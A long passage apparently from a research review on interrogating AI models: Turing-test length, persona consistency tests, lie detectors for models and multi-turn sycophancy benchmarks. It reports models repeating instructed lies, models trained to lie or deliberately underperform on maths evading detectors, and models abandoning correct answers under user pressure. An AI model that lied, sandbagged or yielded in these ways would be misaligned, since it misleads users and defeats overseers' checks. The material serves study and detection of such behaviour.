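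Some of these longer games will end after five hints and others after twenty-five, but accuracy is 88 per cent in both because the interrogator always stops at the same strength of evidence. Comparing short games with long ones would therefore show no relationship between duration and accuracy. The interrogator still needs the time, because cutting every game to one hint would reduce accuracy to 60 per cent.

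Impatience can make longer games look harmful. An interrogator spots an obvious machine quickly but may give up on a difficult one after ten minutes and guess, which would put most of the guesses in long games. This could be why longer games against ELIZA were less accurate. Longer games against LLaMa were more accurate, which might mean that time helped, or only that careful people both take longer and judge better.

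The benchmark games in Canterbury show that longer interrogation doesn't always lead to better judgements. Interrogators spent about 24 minutes on these games on average, compared with 14 on the games with a machine, but were right in only 16 of the 37, or 43 per cent. (One sentence in the paper swaps the scores of the two games, but the tables are correct.) The interrogators presumably took longer because the task was harder, and the extra time didn't get them above chance.

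An experimenter could avoid this problem by assigning time limits at random, using the same model and persona prompt throughout, and not letting anyone finish early. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 35 to 45 per cent, the experimenter would need about 370 games with that model at each time limit. Jones and Bergen had about 150 per model at each limit.

### Other experiments that varied the length

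Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022), in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, used a mobile app to run three-party tests against GPT-3.5-Turbo, with each conversation randomly limited to 1, 5, 10 or 20 exchanges. Interrogators identified the machine every time, even when limited to one exchange, so longer conversations could not improve their accuracy. The result can't show whether length would help against a more convincing machine.

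Rahimov and colleagues compared a two-minute test with a five-minute one, and cite the longer interaction as one reason the second was more robust. They used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. When the model was told to imitate a person, accuracy was 44 per cent in the two-minute version and 71 per cent in the five-minute one. Without those instructions, accuracy was 68 and 93 per cent. Each version had between 29 and 41 participants.

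The two-minute and five-minute versions differed in more than length. The short version was a two-party test. The longer one was a three-party test that also paid a bonus for correct answers, used a quiz to screen out inattentive people and had a human witness who was trying to help the interrogator. Interrogators in the longer version split their time between two witnesses, so they had only slightly more time for each. The scores aren't strictly comparable either, because the witness in the short version was always a machine, and anyone inclined to believe a witness was human would score below 50 per cent. The experiment shows that a better-designed test catches more machines, but not how much of the improvement came from the extra time.

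Rahimov and colleagues' five-minute games also involved more questioning than Jones and Bergen's, with about 14 messages per conversation compared with 8.

The best evidence that extra turns help comes from people who read conversations rather than taking part in them. Wu, Wu and Zhao (2024), in *X-TURING*, gave three models 100 turns of a real person's chat records to imitate. Each model then chatted with another human, and 236 volunteers tried to tell its conversations from real ones on the same topics. The table shows how often the volunteers got it wrong:

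| Model | 3 turns | 10 turns | 110 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51.9% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.8% | 32.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen-110B | 44.6% | 22.7% | 1.1% |

The volunteers were better at recognising all three models after 10 turns than after 3. The increase in turns was about the same as between the five-minute and fifteen-minute games. The experiment covered only 25 topics, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the improvement appeared with all three models.

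The last column reflects a change in the model's writing, so it isn't the stronger evidence for long questioning that it appears to be. The model wrote the first hundred of the 110 turns by itself, including the other person's lines, and a human joined for the last ten. The volunteers read only those ten, so they had no more to go on than in the middle column. In chats where each side sent one message at a time, Claude's messages at ten turns were about 12 words longer than those of the person it was imitating. After the hundred invented turns, they were about 17 words longer.

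The invented history seems to have made the models worse at imitation, rather than revealed a weakness they already had. A long conversation with a real person might not have the same effect, because that person would keep adding genuine human messages to the history.

In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) found no significant trend in accuracy with the length of a spoken dialogue. They collected 2,968 judgements from 397 people who listened to recordings and decided whether the second speaker was human. None of the nine speech systems passed, and even the best convinced listeners less than a third of the time. But the recordings lasted only 20 to 60 seconds and the listeners couldn't ask questions, so the finding can't be generalized to interrogation.

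The systems' failures suggest why a longer conversation might not help. The systems kept track of the conversation almost as well as people. The main giveaways were in the voice, such as regular rhythm, misplaced stress and weak emotion, along with excessive agreement and formality. A listener can hear a flat voice in the first few sentences, and another forty seconds adds little evidence. The same could be true of writing style in a text conversation. If an interrogator already believes that slang and typing errors indicate a person, ten more messages in that style will only reinforce the mistake.

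The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, ran from 1991 to 2019. Temtsin and colleagues recount that its organisers varied the length of the conversations over the years, between 5 and 25 minutes. No program ever won the silver medal, which required fooling half the judges in a three-party test. Most entrants relied on prepared replies and simple rules, so the contest provides little evidence about whether people need five minutes or twenty-five to recognise a language model.

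### What made more difference than time

The persona prompt had a much larger effect than the time limit. Among Prolific participants in the five-minute games, it raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 42 to 75.5 per cent and LLaMa's from 47 to 65 per cent. Tripling the time lowered LLaMa's win rate by 9 points at most. The models without a persona were still told to convince the interrogator that they were human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so.

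An interrogator who spots a model that was given no persona prompt learns how it behaves by default, but learns little about how well it could imitate a person if told how.

Who asks the questions also seems to matter more than how long they have. In the five-minute games, Prolific participants judged LLaMa to be the human 65 per cent of the time, but undergraduates did so only 45 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen suggest that students at the same university could test each other on slang or places to eat on campus. But they also found that the undergraduates did better with almost every kind of question, so local knowledge can't fully explain the difference. The undergraduates were also younger, averaging 21 years old compared with 39 for the Prolific participants. Even with a shared background, the undergraduates picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student in 69 per cent of games.

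Most interrogators used their time to chat rather than to probe. In the five-minute experiments, 61 per cent of games included small talk about daily life or personal details, and half included questions about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12 per cent tested knowledge or reasoning. Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen point out that models can easily imitate such answers because their training text is full of descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

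Interrogators were most accurate when they said something bizarre, such as a string of random letters, or tried a standard trick for overriding a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore them. But few people tried these methods, and those who did may have been better interrogators to begin with, so the figures don't prove that the methods work. If they do work, each takes only one message, so an interrogator who used one in a five-minute conversation could do better than one who made small talk for fifteen minutes.

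The reasons people most often gave for their verdicts were the witness's writing style and the flow of the conversation. Their verdicts were more accurate when they paid attention to how directly a witness handled questions, or noticed that a witness lacked knowledge that any AI should have, so a model has to leave much of its knowledge out of its answers to pass as a person.

People who questioned the other party themselves did not clearly do better than people who only read the transcripts. In the experiment by Rathi and colleagues, 50 people each read 50 transcripts of two-party games and judged 60 per cent correctly, while the original interrogators judged 64 per cent correctly. An earlier version of the experiment had found a gap of 16 points, but its readers and interrogators came from different populations. In the later version, the readers were as good as the interrogators at recognising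 humans and 7 points worse at recognising machines.

The questions still mattered, because readers benefited from ones that someone had chosen to catch a machine. Zhang and colleagues also tested people on transcripts of ordinary chat about topics such as films and sport, in which nobody was trying to catch a machine. Readers labelled the machines correctly only 47 per cent of the time, and longer conversations helped them only slightly. Those conversations mostly involved different models from the one in the mobile app, so the contrast with the app's perfect score is only suggestive. But it fits the idea that a few well-aimed questions help more than a long chat.

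Rahimov and colleagues paid a bonus for correct verdicts, but they introduced it together with the other changes, so its separate effect is unknown. The evidence on whether experience with AI helps is mixed. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted accuracy, but in the speech test, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the least familiar.

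Li and colleagues also found that people missed evidence already present in the recordings. They trained a program to rate recordings on 18 features, such as rhythm and the use of filler words, and to combine the ratings into a verdict. It was right on 96 per cent of the test recordings, compared with 73 per cent for human listeners. The training was essential, since nine general-purpose AI models averaged only 45 per cent as judges. For those recordings at least, listeners were limited by their skill rather than by the length of the dialogue.

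### Hour-long tests and expert interrogators

Jones and Bergen list several experiments that could still give different results: tests lasting an hour or more, interrogators who are experts in AI or psychology, payment for correct answers, and practice with feedback. No hour-long or expert test of a recent model seems to have appeared by December 2026. Temtsin and colleagues excluded experts because Turing said in 1952 that the interrogator should not be an expert on machines. This is sensible for reproducing Turing's test, but it leaves open what a trained interrogator could do in the same twelve minutes.

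The models tested are also old. GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet were already dated when some of these papers appeared, and GPT-5, the newest model in the text-based tests, has had several successors. Newer models may be better at keeping up a persona, but Li and colleagues expect the test to become harder for machines as the public gets used to them.

Even the fifteen-minute games were short when measured in turns. An interrogator had about eleven turns with each witness, compared with fifty in the interviews that Kim and colleagues gave their artificial characters. An hour at the same pace would allow about 44 turns, enough to return to an early detail and check whether the witness gave the same answer.

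## Finding contradictions and false statements through follow-up questions

Kim and colleagues designed their fifty-turn interview to return to early details in this way. Their test, PICon, questions *persona agents*, chat models that play a particular person so that researchers can use them in place of human participants in surveys, product tests or medical training. An agent that gives two different ages, or claims to teach a course that no university offers, is a poor stand-in for a person. PICon checks whether an agent's statements contradict each other or the facts.

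### The PICon interview

GPT-5 asks the interview questions, GPT-5.1 picks out names and claims that a web search could check, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores the transcript.

The session opens with ten fixed questions about age, occupation, finances and family, taken from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire. Forty chained questions follow, each based on what the persona has already said. In one example, a persona claims to be a full-time professor, and the interrogator asks for the exact code of a course it taught last semester. The persona answers CS 161 at UC Berkeley. GPT-5.1 extracts the claim that Berkeley offers this course, GPT-5 searches the web for it, and the persona has to confirm that the course in the search results is the one it meant. When the interrogator later asks about the terms of the job, the persona says it is part-time, which contradicts its earlier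 claim to be full-time. At the end, the interrogator repeats the ten opening questions. These repeated questions and the confirmation questions are in addition to the fifty turns.

Kim and colleagues calculate three scores from the transcript. One of them, *internal consistency*, is the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), of cooperativeness (the share of replies that give a substantive answer) and non-contradiction (the share that don't conflict with anything the persona said earlier). The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number. An agent named Consistent LLM had a cooperativeness of 0.20 and a non-contradiction rate of 0.96, which have an ordinary average of 0.58 but a harmonic mean of about 0.33. The published figure is 0.31 because Kim and colleagues score each persona before averaging. The human volunteers, with 0.86 and 0.94, scored 0.90.

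*External consistency* is also a harmonic mean, combining coverage (the share of turns that contain a checkable claim) with the share of confirmed claims that the web evidence does not refute. *Retest consistency* is the share of the ten opening questions that get the same answer the second time.

Besides the 63 volunteers, the researchers interviewed eight groups of ten personas. One group came from Character.ai. Two others used OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM, which are models with extra training in playing characters. The remaining five used Gemini 3 Flash with a written profile or stored notes about the character.

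| Group | Cooperativeness | Non-contradiction | Internal | External | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Character.ai | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| DeepPersona | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Descriptive Persona | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
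| Twin 2K 500 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

### Fewer contradictions than people

No group matched the volunteers across all three scores, and Kim and colleagues take this to support the idea that interrogation exposes a fabricated identity. But five of the eight groups contradicted themselves less often than the volunteers did, and lost marks because they didn't answer. Consistent LLM often gave irrelevant replies, and the Twin 2K 500 personas often declined to give details.

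A reply with no content also counts as free of contradiction, so a model that rarely answers scores better than it should. Consistent LLM contradicted itself in 4 per cent of its replies but gave a substantive answer in only 20 per cent. If all the contradictions came in substantive answers, one in five of those answers was contradictory. The same correction gives a rate of about 7 per cent for the human volunteers and between 3 and 5 per cent for the other four groups. Those four still have lower rates than the volunteers, although the figures are rounded averages and the differences are small.

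The number of contradictions in a session is therefore a poor test of whether an identity is real. In a fifty-turn interview, the chance of at least one contradiction is about 95 per cent at the volunteers' rate and about 63 per cent for a DeepPersona character, at 2 per cent per reply. If a tester has to choose between the two, finding at least one contradiction makes the person the better guess.

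Some contradictions are easy to spot, as when one persona said it was a retired school librarian and later said it was working at an elementary school in Mississippi. Another persona's statements implied that its spouse died in 2004, fourteen years before their wedding. This contradiction is harder to catch because any two of the three statements behind it are compatible. Earlier tests would have missed it because they compared each reply only with the persona's written profile or with one other reply.

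The chance of finding contradictions seems to be a strong argument for long sessions, because the number of combinations that could conflict grows much faster than the number of statements. Ten statements form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, while fifty form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. If every combination were equally likely to conflict, the chance of a contradiction on each new turn would rise steeply as the interview went on.

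### How the scores change with length

When Kim and colleagues repeated their analysis with different numbers of turns, internal consistency and retest consistency declined only slightly in most groups, and external consistency showed no clear trend. The groups stayed in roughly the same order, so a tester who only wanted to know which system played its characters best could have stopped well before turn 50.

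The internal score is a rate, so a slight decline means that later turns were only a little worse than earlier ones. A longer interview therefore finds more contradictions mostly because it contains more replies. Kim and colleagues suggest that the score declines because the growing history takes up more of the text the model has to process. It could also decline because the questions become more specific as the interview proceeds. The score doesn't distinguish contradictions from refusals to answer, so an increase in either could lower it.

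It is also uncertain whether chaining the questions helps. Kim and colleagues argue that chained questions expose contradictions that independent ones would miss, but their main experiment has no comparison group that answered the same number of unrelated questions.

A smaller experiment suggests that the choice of questions matters. The researchers took one persona from each group and spent the whole interview on a single subject: current work, field of work or education. Average internal consistency fell from 0.69 in the standard interview to between 0.59 and 0.64. Some personas stopped giving substantive answers. Others, including the one from Character.ai, invented details that their profiles didn't contain, then contradicted them when the interrogator came back to the subject. The Twin 2K 500 persona scored 0.11 on its field of work and 0.88 on its education, presumably because its profile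 covered only its education. With one persona per group, these results can't be used to rank the systems, but they suggest that a tester should focus on subjects the profile is likely to say little about.

### Retesting in the same session and in a new one

If a model changes an answer at the end of a long interview, the interview may have weakened the persona. To test this, Kim and colleagues also asked the ten opening questions again in a new session. The original answers and those from the new session both came from the start of a conversation, so the length of the interview could not explain any differences between them.

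| Group | Same answers, end of same session | Same answers, new session |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive Persona | 98% | 82% |
| Twin 2K 500 | 95% | 79% |
| Nemotron | 93% | 84% |
| DeepPersona | 89% | 92% |
| Human Simulacra | 83% | 87% |
| Character.ai | 46% | 55% |
| Consistent LLM | 14% | 31% |
| OpenCharacter | 14% | 59% |

Interview length does not explain most of Character.ai's instability. Its characters changed 45 per cent of their answers in a new session and 54 per cent after the long interview, a small difference given how much individual characters varied. One persona's stated year of birth changed from 1999 to 1944, and a tester could have found a change like that with two short conversations.

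OpenCharacter is the clearest case of a long session making answers less consistent: 59 per cent of its answers matched in a new session, but only 14 per cent did at the end of the interview. The drop need not mean that it had adopted a different identity, because by then most of its replies didn't address the question. A reply that gives no age, for example, can't match an earlier one that did.

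The long session made the top three groups in the table look more stable than they were. The Descriptive Persona characters repeated 98 per cent of their answers when the original answers were still in the conversation, but only 82 per cent in a new session, probably because a model can copy an earlier answer that it can still see. A tester who wants to know whether a model has a settled answer should therefore repeat the question in separate sessions, which also takes much less work than asking forty questions in between.

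### Checking statements against the world

A contradiction doesn't reveal which statement is false, and a model can be consistently wrong. Checking a claim against an outside source avoids both problems and can work on the first reply. One persona in PICon gave a web address for a company called East Town Heritage Tours, but a search found no such site. Another attributed a degree to a real business school that doesn't offer it.

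A long interview still helps by producing more claims to check. The external consistency score can mislead, though, because it rewards making more claims. Character.ai scored higher than the human volunteers, and highest overall, even though the evidence refuted about a fifth of its confirmed claims. It made checkable claims on 66 per cent of turns, compared with 51 per cent for the volunteers, since much of an ordinary life isn't recorded online.

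A persona can also avoid having a claim refuted at the confirmation step by answering that the search result isn't what it meant, which removes the claim from the score. Consistent LLM rejected 69 per cent of its own claims at this stage, so its record of no refuted claims is based on fewer than a third of the claims it made.

In *cross-examination*, one model questions another to find false statements without using an outside source. The examiner asks about the consequences of a claim and looks for answers that don't fit. Suppose the booking assistant says that a hotel opened in 1998. Some turns later, the examiner might ask which film stars stayed there in the 1980s. If the assistant names two, at least one of its statements is wrong. Cohen and colleagues proposed a version of this method in *LM vs LM* (2023). In *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues listed it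 among the methods for finding mistakes that testers might also use to detect lies. They noted that a second model used to verify claims may know less than the model it is checking.

Later tests still use a model to ask questions, but they give the model that judges the answers access to documents. PICon does this with web searches. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) went further and had the judge read the full text of the sources a model cited. On a sample of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators 97 per cent of the time on whether a source existed and 88 per cent on whether it supported the claim.

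Checking whether a source supports a claim finds many more errors than checking whether the source exists. GPT-5.2, with reasoning and web search switched on, cited a wrong or non-existent source for 6 per cent of its claims about research papers. For 52 per cent of the claims, the source did not support what the model said about it. An interrogator should therefore ask where in the source the claim appears, because asking only for a reference will miss most of these errors.

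### Detecting lies with unrelated questions

Direct follow-up questions work badly if the model defends its false statement. Pacchiardi and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to lie, then asked about the lie without telling it to keep lying. The model repeated the lie more than 80 per cent of the time, and more than 90 per cent if the prompt had it reason privately before each answer. It never admitted lying when they asked, "Did you just lie?"

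They therefore built a detector that ignores the subject of the lie. It follows a suspicious answer with 48 fixed yes-or-no questions. Some are about lying in general, some about simple facts, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia, and some have no right answer, such as a request to pick yes or no at random. A statistical method called logistic regression then uses the answers to estimate the probability that the model has just lied.

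The tester asks each of the 48 questions in a separate short conversation, not in one long session. After recording an answer, the tester resets the conversation to the point just after the suspected lie, so every question comes one turn after it. Pacchiardi and colleagues did this to stop one answer from influencing the next, and left asking the questions in sequence to later work.

To separate lies from ignorance, the researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly under normal conditions. They measured the detector by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When GPT-3.5 was instructed to lie, the AUC was close to 1, even on new topics. For models trained to lie, it ranged from 0.46 to 1.00, with most results above 0.85. It was 0.76 when nobody told the model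 to lie but a lie would help it reach a goal, such as selling a phone with a poor battery. When the model had agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, the AUC was 0.42, slightly worse than guessing. Using the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no", instead of the answers alone, raised it from 0.42 to 0.74.

The detector seems to respond more to whether a model is about to lie than to whether it has lied. It raised false alarms for models that had been told to lie but had not yet answered anything, and it missed lies when the model had since been told to be truthful.

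The method has had mixed results on models newer than GPT-3.5. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested a 50-question version on 31 open models. When the models lied on instruction, the method generally worked better on the more capable ones. But it did no better than guessing on models trained to lie about one particular habit, such as deliberately getting maths questions wrong, even with a separate detector fitted to each model. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, fell from 85 per cent for instructed lies to 50 per cent for trained ones.

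The detector did almost as badly when Cooney and colleagues gave ordinary models written instructions to hide one belief, that the user was a man or a woman, so training wasn't the only cause. One possible explanation is that hiding a single belief doesn't change a model's answers to unrelated questions. This can't be the full explanation, though, because the 2023 detector did work on instructed lies restricted to one topic. Cooney and colleagues report that *Liars' Bench*, a 2025 comparison by Kretschmar and colleagues, had already found results near chance in many settings.

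A low score from this detector is therefore very weak evidence of honesty in a current model. Still, the method shows interrogators that asking many questions from the same point in a conversation can reveal something a direct accusation does not, without making the conversation longer.

### Answers that get worse over several turns

A long conversation may uncover false statements, but it can also make a model wrong about things it would otherwise get right. The best-known evidence comes from Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 tasks that models can do from a single message, such as writing code, querying a database or solving a word problem, and split each one into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn.

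In one of the problems, Jay is making snowballs for a fight. The user first asks how long until he is ready, then mentions that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and finally that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message will say three hours. The right answer is five, because eight snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains only twelve.

Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times with each of 15 models, for more than 200,000 conversations. Scores were 39 per cent lower on average when the information came in pieces over several messages. Every model got worse on every task, even though the conversation gave it several attempts and ended as soon as one was correct. When the researchers listed the same pieces in a single message, models kept 95 per cent of their original score, so the splitting had lost little information.

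The drop came mainly from inconsistency between runs. Laban and colleagues defined a model's *aptitude* on a task as its score in its best runs (the 90th percentile), and its *unreliability* as the gap between that score and the score in its worst runs (the 10th percentile). In conversation, aptitude fell by 16 per cent while unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The models could usually still do the task but often failed. A wrong answer that an interrogator gets late in one session may therefore not come back if the same session runs again.

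Random word choice explains only part of this. With the randomness setting at zero, the gap for GPT-4o was 3 points when it got the whole task at once, but still about 30 in conversation. A small early difference can change the rest of the conversation. Models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too soon, and then build on it even after the user gave information that ruled it out.

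More turns did not make the problem much worse. Laban and colleagues split 31 of the tasks into two to eight pieces, and both models they tested became unreliable with only two pieces. Turn count alone is therefore a poor guide to this risk. The models became unreliable because they had to respond before they had all the information they needed. An interrogator can avoid some, but not all, of the damage by asking complete questions. GPT-4o's score rose from 59 to 77 when the user ended the conversation by restating every detail in one message, but it scored 91 when the same list was the only message.

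### Newer models and factual questions

Newer models have the same weakness, though some have less of it. Li and colleagues used these same tasks in their experiment with the word "Acknowledged". They also compared single messages with piecemeal conversations. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores were lower in the piecemeal conversations by 0.14 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.16 for Grok 4.5, 0.19 for the much older GPT-4o and 0.22 for the small open model Qwen3-14B. Grok had the highest score on single messages but not the smallest drop, so the model that does best on a short test doesn't necessarily lose the least in a longer conversation.

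Models also answer factual questions less accurately when they receive the question in pieces. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested ten models on questions that require combining several facts, presented either whole or one piece at a time. Without any documents to consult, the models' average score for matching the correct answer fell from 0.230 with whole questions to 0.190 with pieces, a relative drop of 17 per cent. Looking up documents raised the scores but did not remove the drop.

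Studies with more natural conversations also find lower scores in later turns, but the cause is harder to identify. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), models answered real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5 scored 75 out of 100 on the first question and 59 on the third, then stayed at about 60. If longer conversations steadily reduced performance, the score would have kept falling. The follow-up questions may have been harder than the opening ones, and fewer conversations reached the later turns.

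A model's performance over a conversation also depends on what the user asks for. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models over eight turns of changes to a piece of code. In 40 to 73 per cent of tasks, depending on the model, something that had worked earlier stopped working, and later turns rarely restored it. These failures were concentrated in certain requests, such as making the code handle errors or accept new kinds of input. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), users changed their minds partway through, and accuracy was up to about 30 per cent lower than with a single message.

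HalluHard shows that errors can also become less common as a conversation continues. Fan and colleagues asked models an opening question and two follow-ups in four fields. The rate of unsupported claims rose over the three turns in law, medicine and research. It fell in coding, probably because those conversations moved from broad requests to narrow ones that gave the models fewer opportunities to make things up.

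### Separating errors uncovered from errors caused

A false statement on turn 30 might be one the model would have made on turn 1, or it might have arisen from the conversation. Whether the model repeats earlier errors is one clue. Fan and colleagues counted how many of the wrong references in a model's first reply to a research question appeared again later. For GPT-5.2 it was 34 of 166 (20 per cent), and for most of the other models it was below 10 per cent. Repeated references can explain only part of the errors in later turns.

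A stronger test gives the model a conversation history it did not write. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT and IBM, had GPT-5.2 continue 150 real conversations between other people and ChatGPT. A judge model flagged 14 per cent of GPT-5.2's replies for carrying over something inappropriate from an earlier reply. In 27 cases this was a false fact, so GPT-5.2 was adopting a mistake it had not made.

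The researchers then retested the three most common kinds of carry-over, 96 cases in all. They replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, mostly from Wikipedia, and generated the flagged answers again. The judge flagged none of the new answers. Some flags would probably have disappeared on any second attempt, since the researchers retested only answers that had already been flagged. But if length alone had been the cause, many should have remained.

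A tester can combine this method with the replay test. Suppose the booking assistant falsely says on turn 3 that a hotel has a pool, and on turn 30 recommends the hotel to a customer who wants to swim. The tester asks about the pool in twenty new sessions. If the assistant often invents a pool in those sessions too, the interrogation uncovered an existing error. If it always answers correctly, something in the conversation caused the mistake, and the tester can replay turn 30 with the false reply on turn 3 replaced by neutral text. When two statements contradict each other, the tester needs to check both this way.

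Finding the reply that caused an error is less certain. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced the model's earlier replies one at a time, letting it continue from each change. In 64 per cent of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. A reply's distance from the final question made almost no difference to its influence. But each conversation got about six new attempts, so some of the improvements must have been luck. When Li and colleagues reran 60 of the replacements with the largest effects twice each, 17 did not give the same kind of result every time, even with the randomness setting at zero. If a tester removes a suspicious reply, replays the conversation once and gets a better answer, that does not yet show that the reply caused the error.

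## Testing whether a model gives way under repeated pressure

The models in those experiments went wrong without anyone arguing with them. When a user does argue, a model can drop a correct answer, as the booking assistant did when a customer insisted that Porto was the capital of Portugal. It can also write something it had refused to write. Researchers mostly study the first under sycophancy and the second under safety, but a tester can plot an exposure curve for either by counting the turn at which the model gives way as exposure.

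In such a test, the wrong answer is an induced trait, because the model gave the right one until the user objected. The tester is looking for a readiness to yield, which only pressure can bring out, so inducing the answer isn't a flaw in the test. The tester will find it harder to establish whether the pressure caused the change, rather than chance or the length of the session, and whether real users push as hard.

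### From one challenge to 25 turns

In the simplest version of this test, researchers challenge a model's first answer once and record whether the model changes it. Laban and colleagues did this in the 2024 FlipFlop experiment. Performance dropped, but a single challenge doesn't show how performance changes with further challenges.

SYCON-Bench (Hong and colleagues, 2025) puts a model through five rounds of pressure and records the round in which it first abandons its position. The objections are scripted. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) note in *FIGS* that in one of the benchmark's three settings, the user sends the same disagreement every time, whatever the model replies.

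*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) replaces the script with a second model that reads each reply before objecting, and extends sessions to as many as 25 turns. Each session opens with one of 200 questions. Half contain a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect waiting cars by weight. The other half ask for advice based on a stereotype about a group.

The target model should correct the assumption. The interrogator, Claude Sonnet 5, plays a user who has always believed it. On each later turn, the interrogator chooses one of 24 ways of arguing (23 recognised fallacies and plain disagreement) and writes a single sentence. It must add something new each time and may never concede.

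Claude Sonnet 5 also scores every reply from 4 (a firm correction) to 0 (what Tang and colleagues call collapse). A reply counts as a collapse only if the model asserts the false claim in its own voice as a general truth. Apologising, dropping the subject or accepting the claim for the sake of argument does not count. The session stops at the first collapse or after turn 25.

Because the rule is so strict, a model can still give way a good deal in a session without collapsing. As a target, Claude Sonnet 5 did not collapse in 26 of the 100 sessions on false assumptions, but in 21 of those 26 it gave at least one weak reply that left out the correct fact. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not collapse in 38 of the sessions on stereotypes, but in 16 of those 38 it endorsed treating someone differently because of their group.

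### What turns 6 to 25 add

The table shows, for each of four commercial models, the percentage of sessions in which the model had collapsed by a given turn. The turn 1 column counts questions on which the model never stated the correct position, and Tang and colleagues include these in the later figures too.

| Target model | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 | Added by turns 6–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
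| *False assumptions* | | | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 51 | 93 | 97 | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 50 | 76 | 92 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 42 | 62 | 74 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 25 | 45 | 65 | 40 |
| *Stereotypes* | | | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 41 | 54 | 62 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 30 | 46 | 55 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 9 | 15 | 21 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

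Turns 6 to 25 added between 12 and 46 points, and at least half of each gain came by turn 10. GPT-5.6 Terra's results on stereotypes are the strongest evidence for long sessions. None of its hundred sessions collapsed in the first five turns, but ten collapsed between turns 6 and 10.

The four models ranked in the same order after five turns as they did after 25, for both kinds of question. A tester can therefore stop early to find out which model is steadier, but needs a longer test to estimate how often a persistent user will succeed.

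The chance that a model gives way on each turn is more informative than the exposure curve, which can rise even when later turns are no riskier, as the arithmetic of exposure curves showed. For Claude Sonnet 5 on false assumptions, the published figures imply a chance of about 12 per cent per turn over turns 2 to 5, 8 per cent over turns 6 to 10, and less than 2 per cent after turn 15. A mixture of easy and hard questions could explain this decline.

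Gemini showed the opposite pattern. Its chance of collapsing on a false assumption rose from about 15 per cent per turn over turns 2 to 5 to 32 per cent over turns 6 to 10, so something must have changed during the sessions. The growing conversation history may have weakened the model's resistance. The interrogator's arguments may also have changed. It needs a new argument every turn, and some, such as irritation at having explained the point several times, only make sense later in a session.

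A 25-turn test also gives a model more chances to give way than a 5-turn test. Tang and colleagues ran one session per question, so their results don't show what five separate five-turn sessions would have found. If Gemini were equally likely to give way on every question, five short sessions would make it give way at least once on about 96 per cent of the false assumptions it first corrected, compared with 97 per cent in the single long session. Questions differ in difficulty, so short sessions would do somewhat worse than this calculation suggests, but the study doesn't prove that one long session works better.

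The case for long sessions is stronger for GPT-5.6 Terra on stereotypes. The model did not give way in any of a hundred five-turn sessions, which is consistent with a true rate of at most about 3 per cent per session. At that rate, it would give way in at least one of five short sessions 14 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for one long session.

The judge's false alarms add up over a long session too. If it wrongly flagged one in every hundred steady replies, it would count about a fifth of steady 25-turn sessions as collapses, which is roughly the collapse rate for Claude and GPT on stereotypes. A human annotator checked 100 turns, half of which the judge had called collapses, and agreed with it on 88. Even if every disagreement was a false alarm, 80 per cent of the sampled collapses on stereotypes and 72 per cent of those on false assumptions were real. Claude Sonnet 5 judged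 its own replies as well as the other models', so there is more reason to doubt its scores than theirs.

### How the user argues

The quality of the pressure mattered as much as its duration. Tang and colleagues varied the interrogator while questioning DeepSeek V4 Pro about false assumptions:

| Interrogator | Collapsed by turn 5 | Collapsed by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scripts from SYCON-Bench | 20% | not tested |
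| Adaptive, four kinds of argument | 33% | 81% |
| Adaptive, weaker model (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 46% | 75% |
| Full SPINE version | 50% | 92% |

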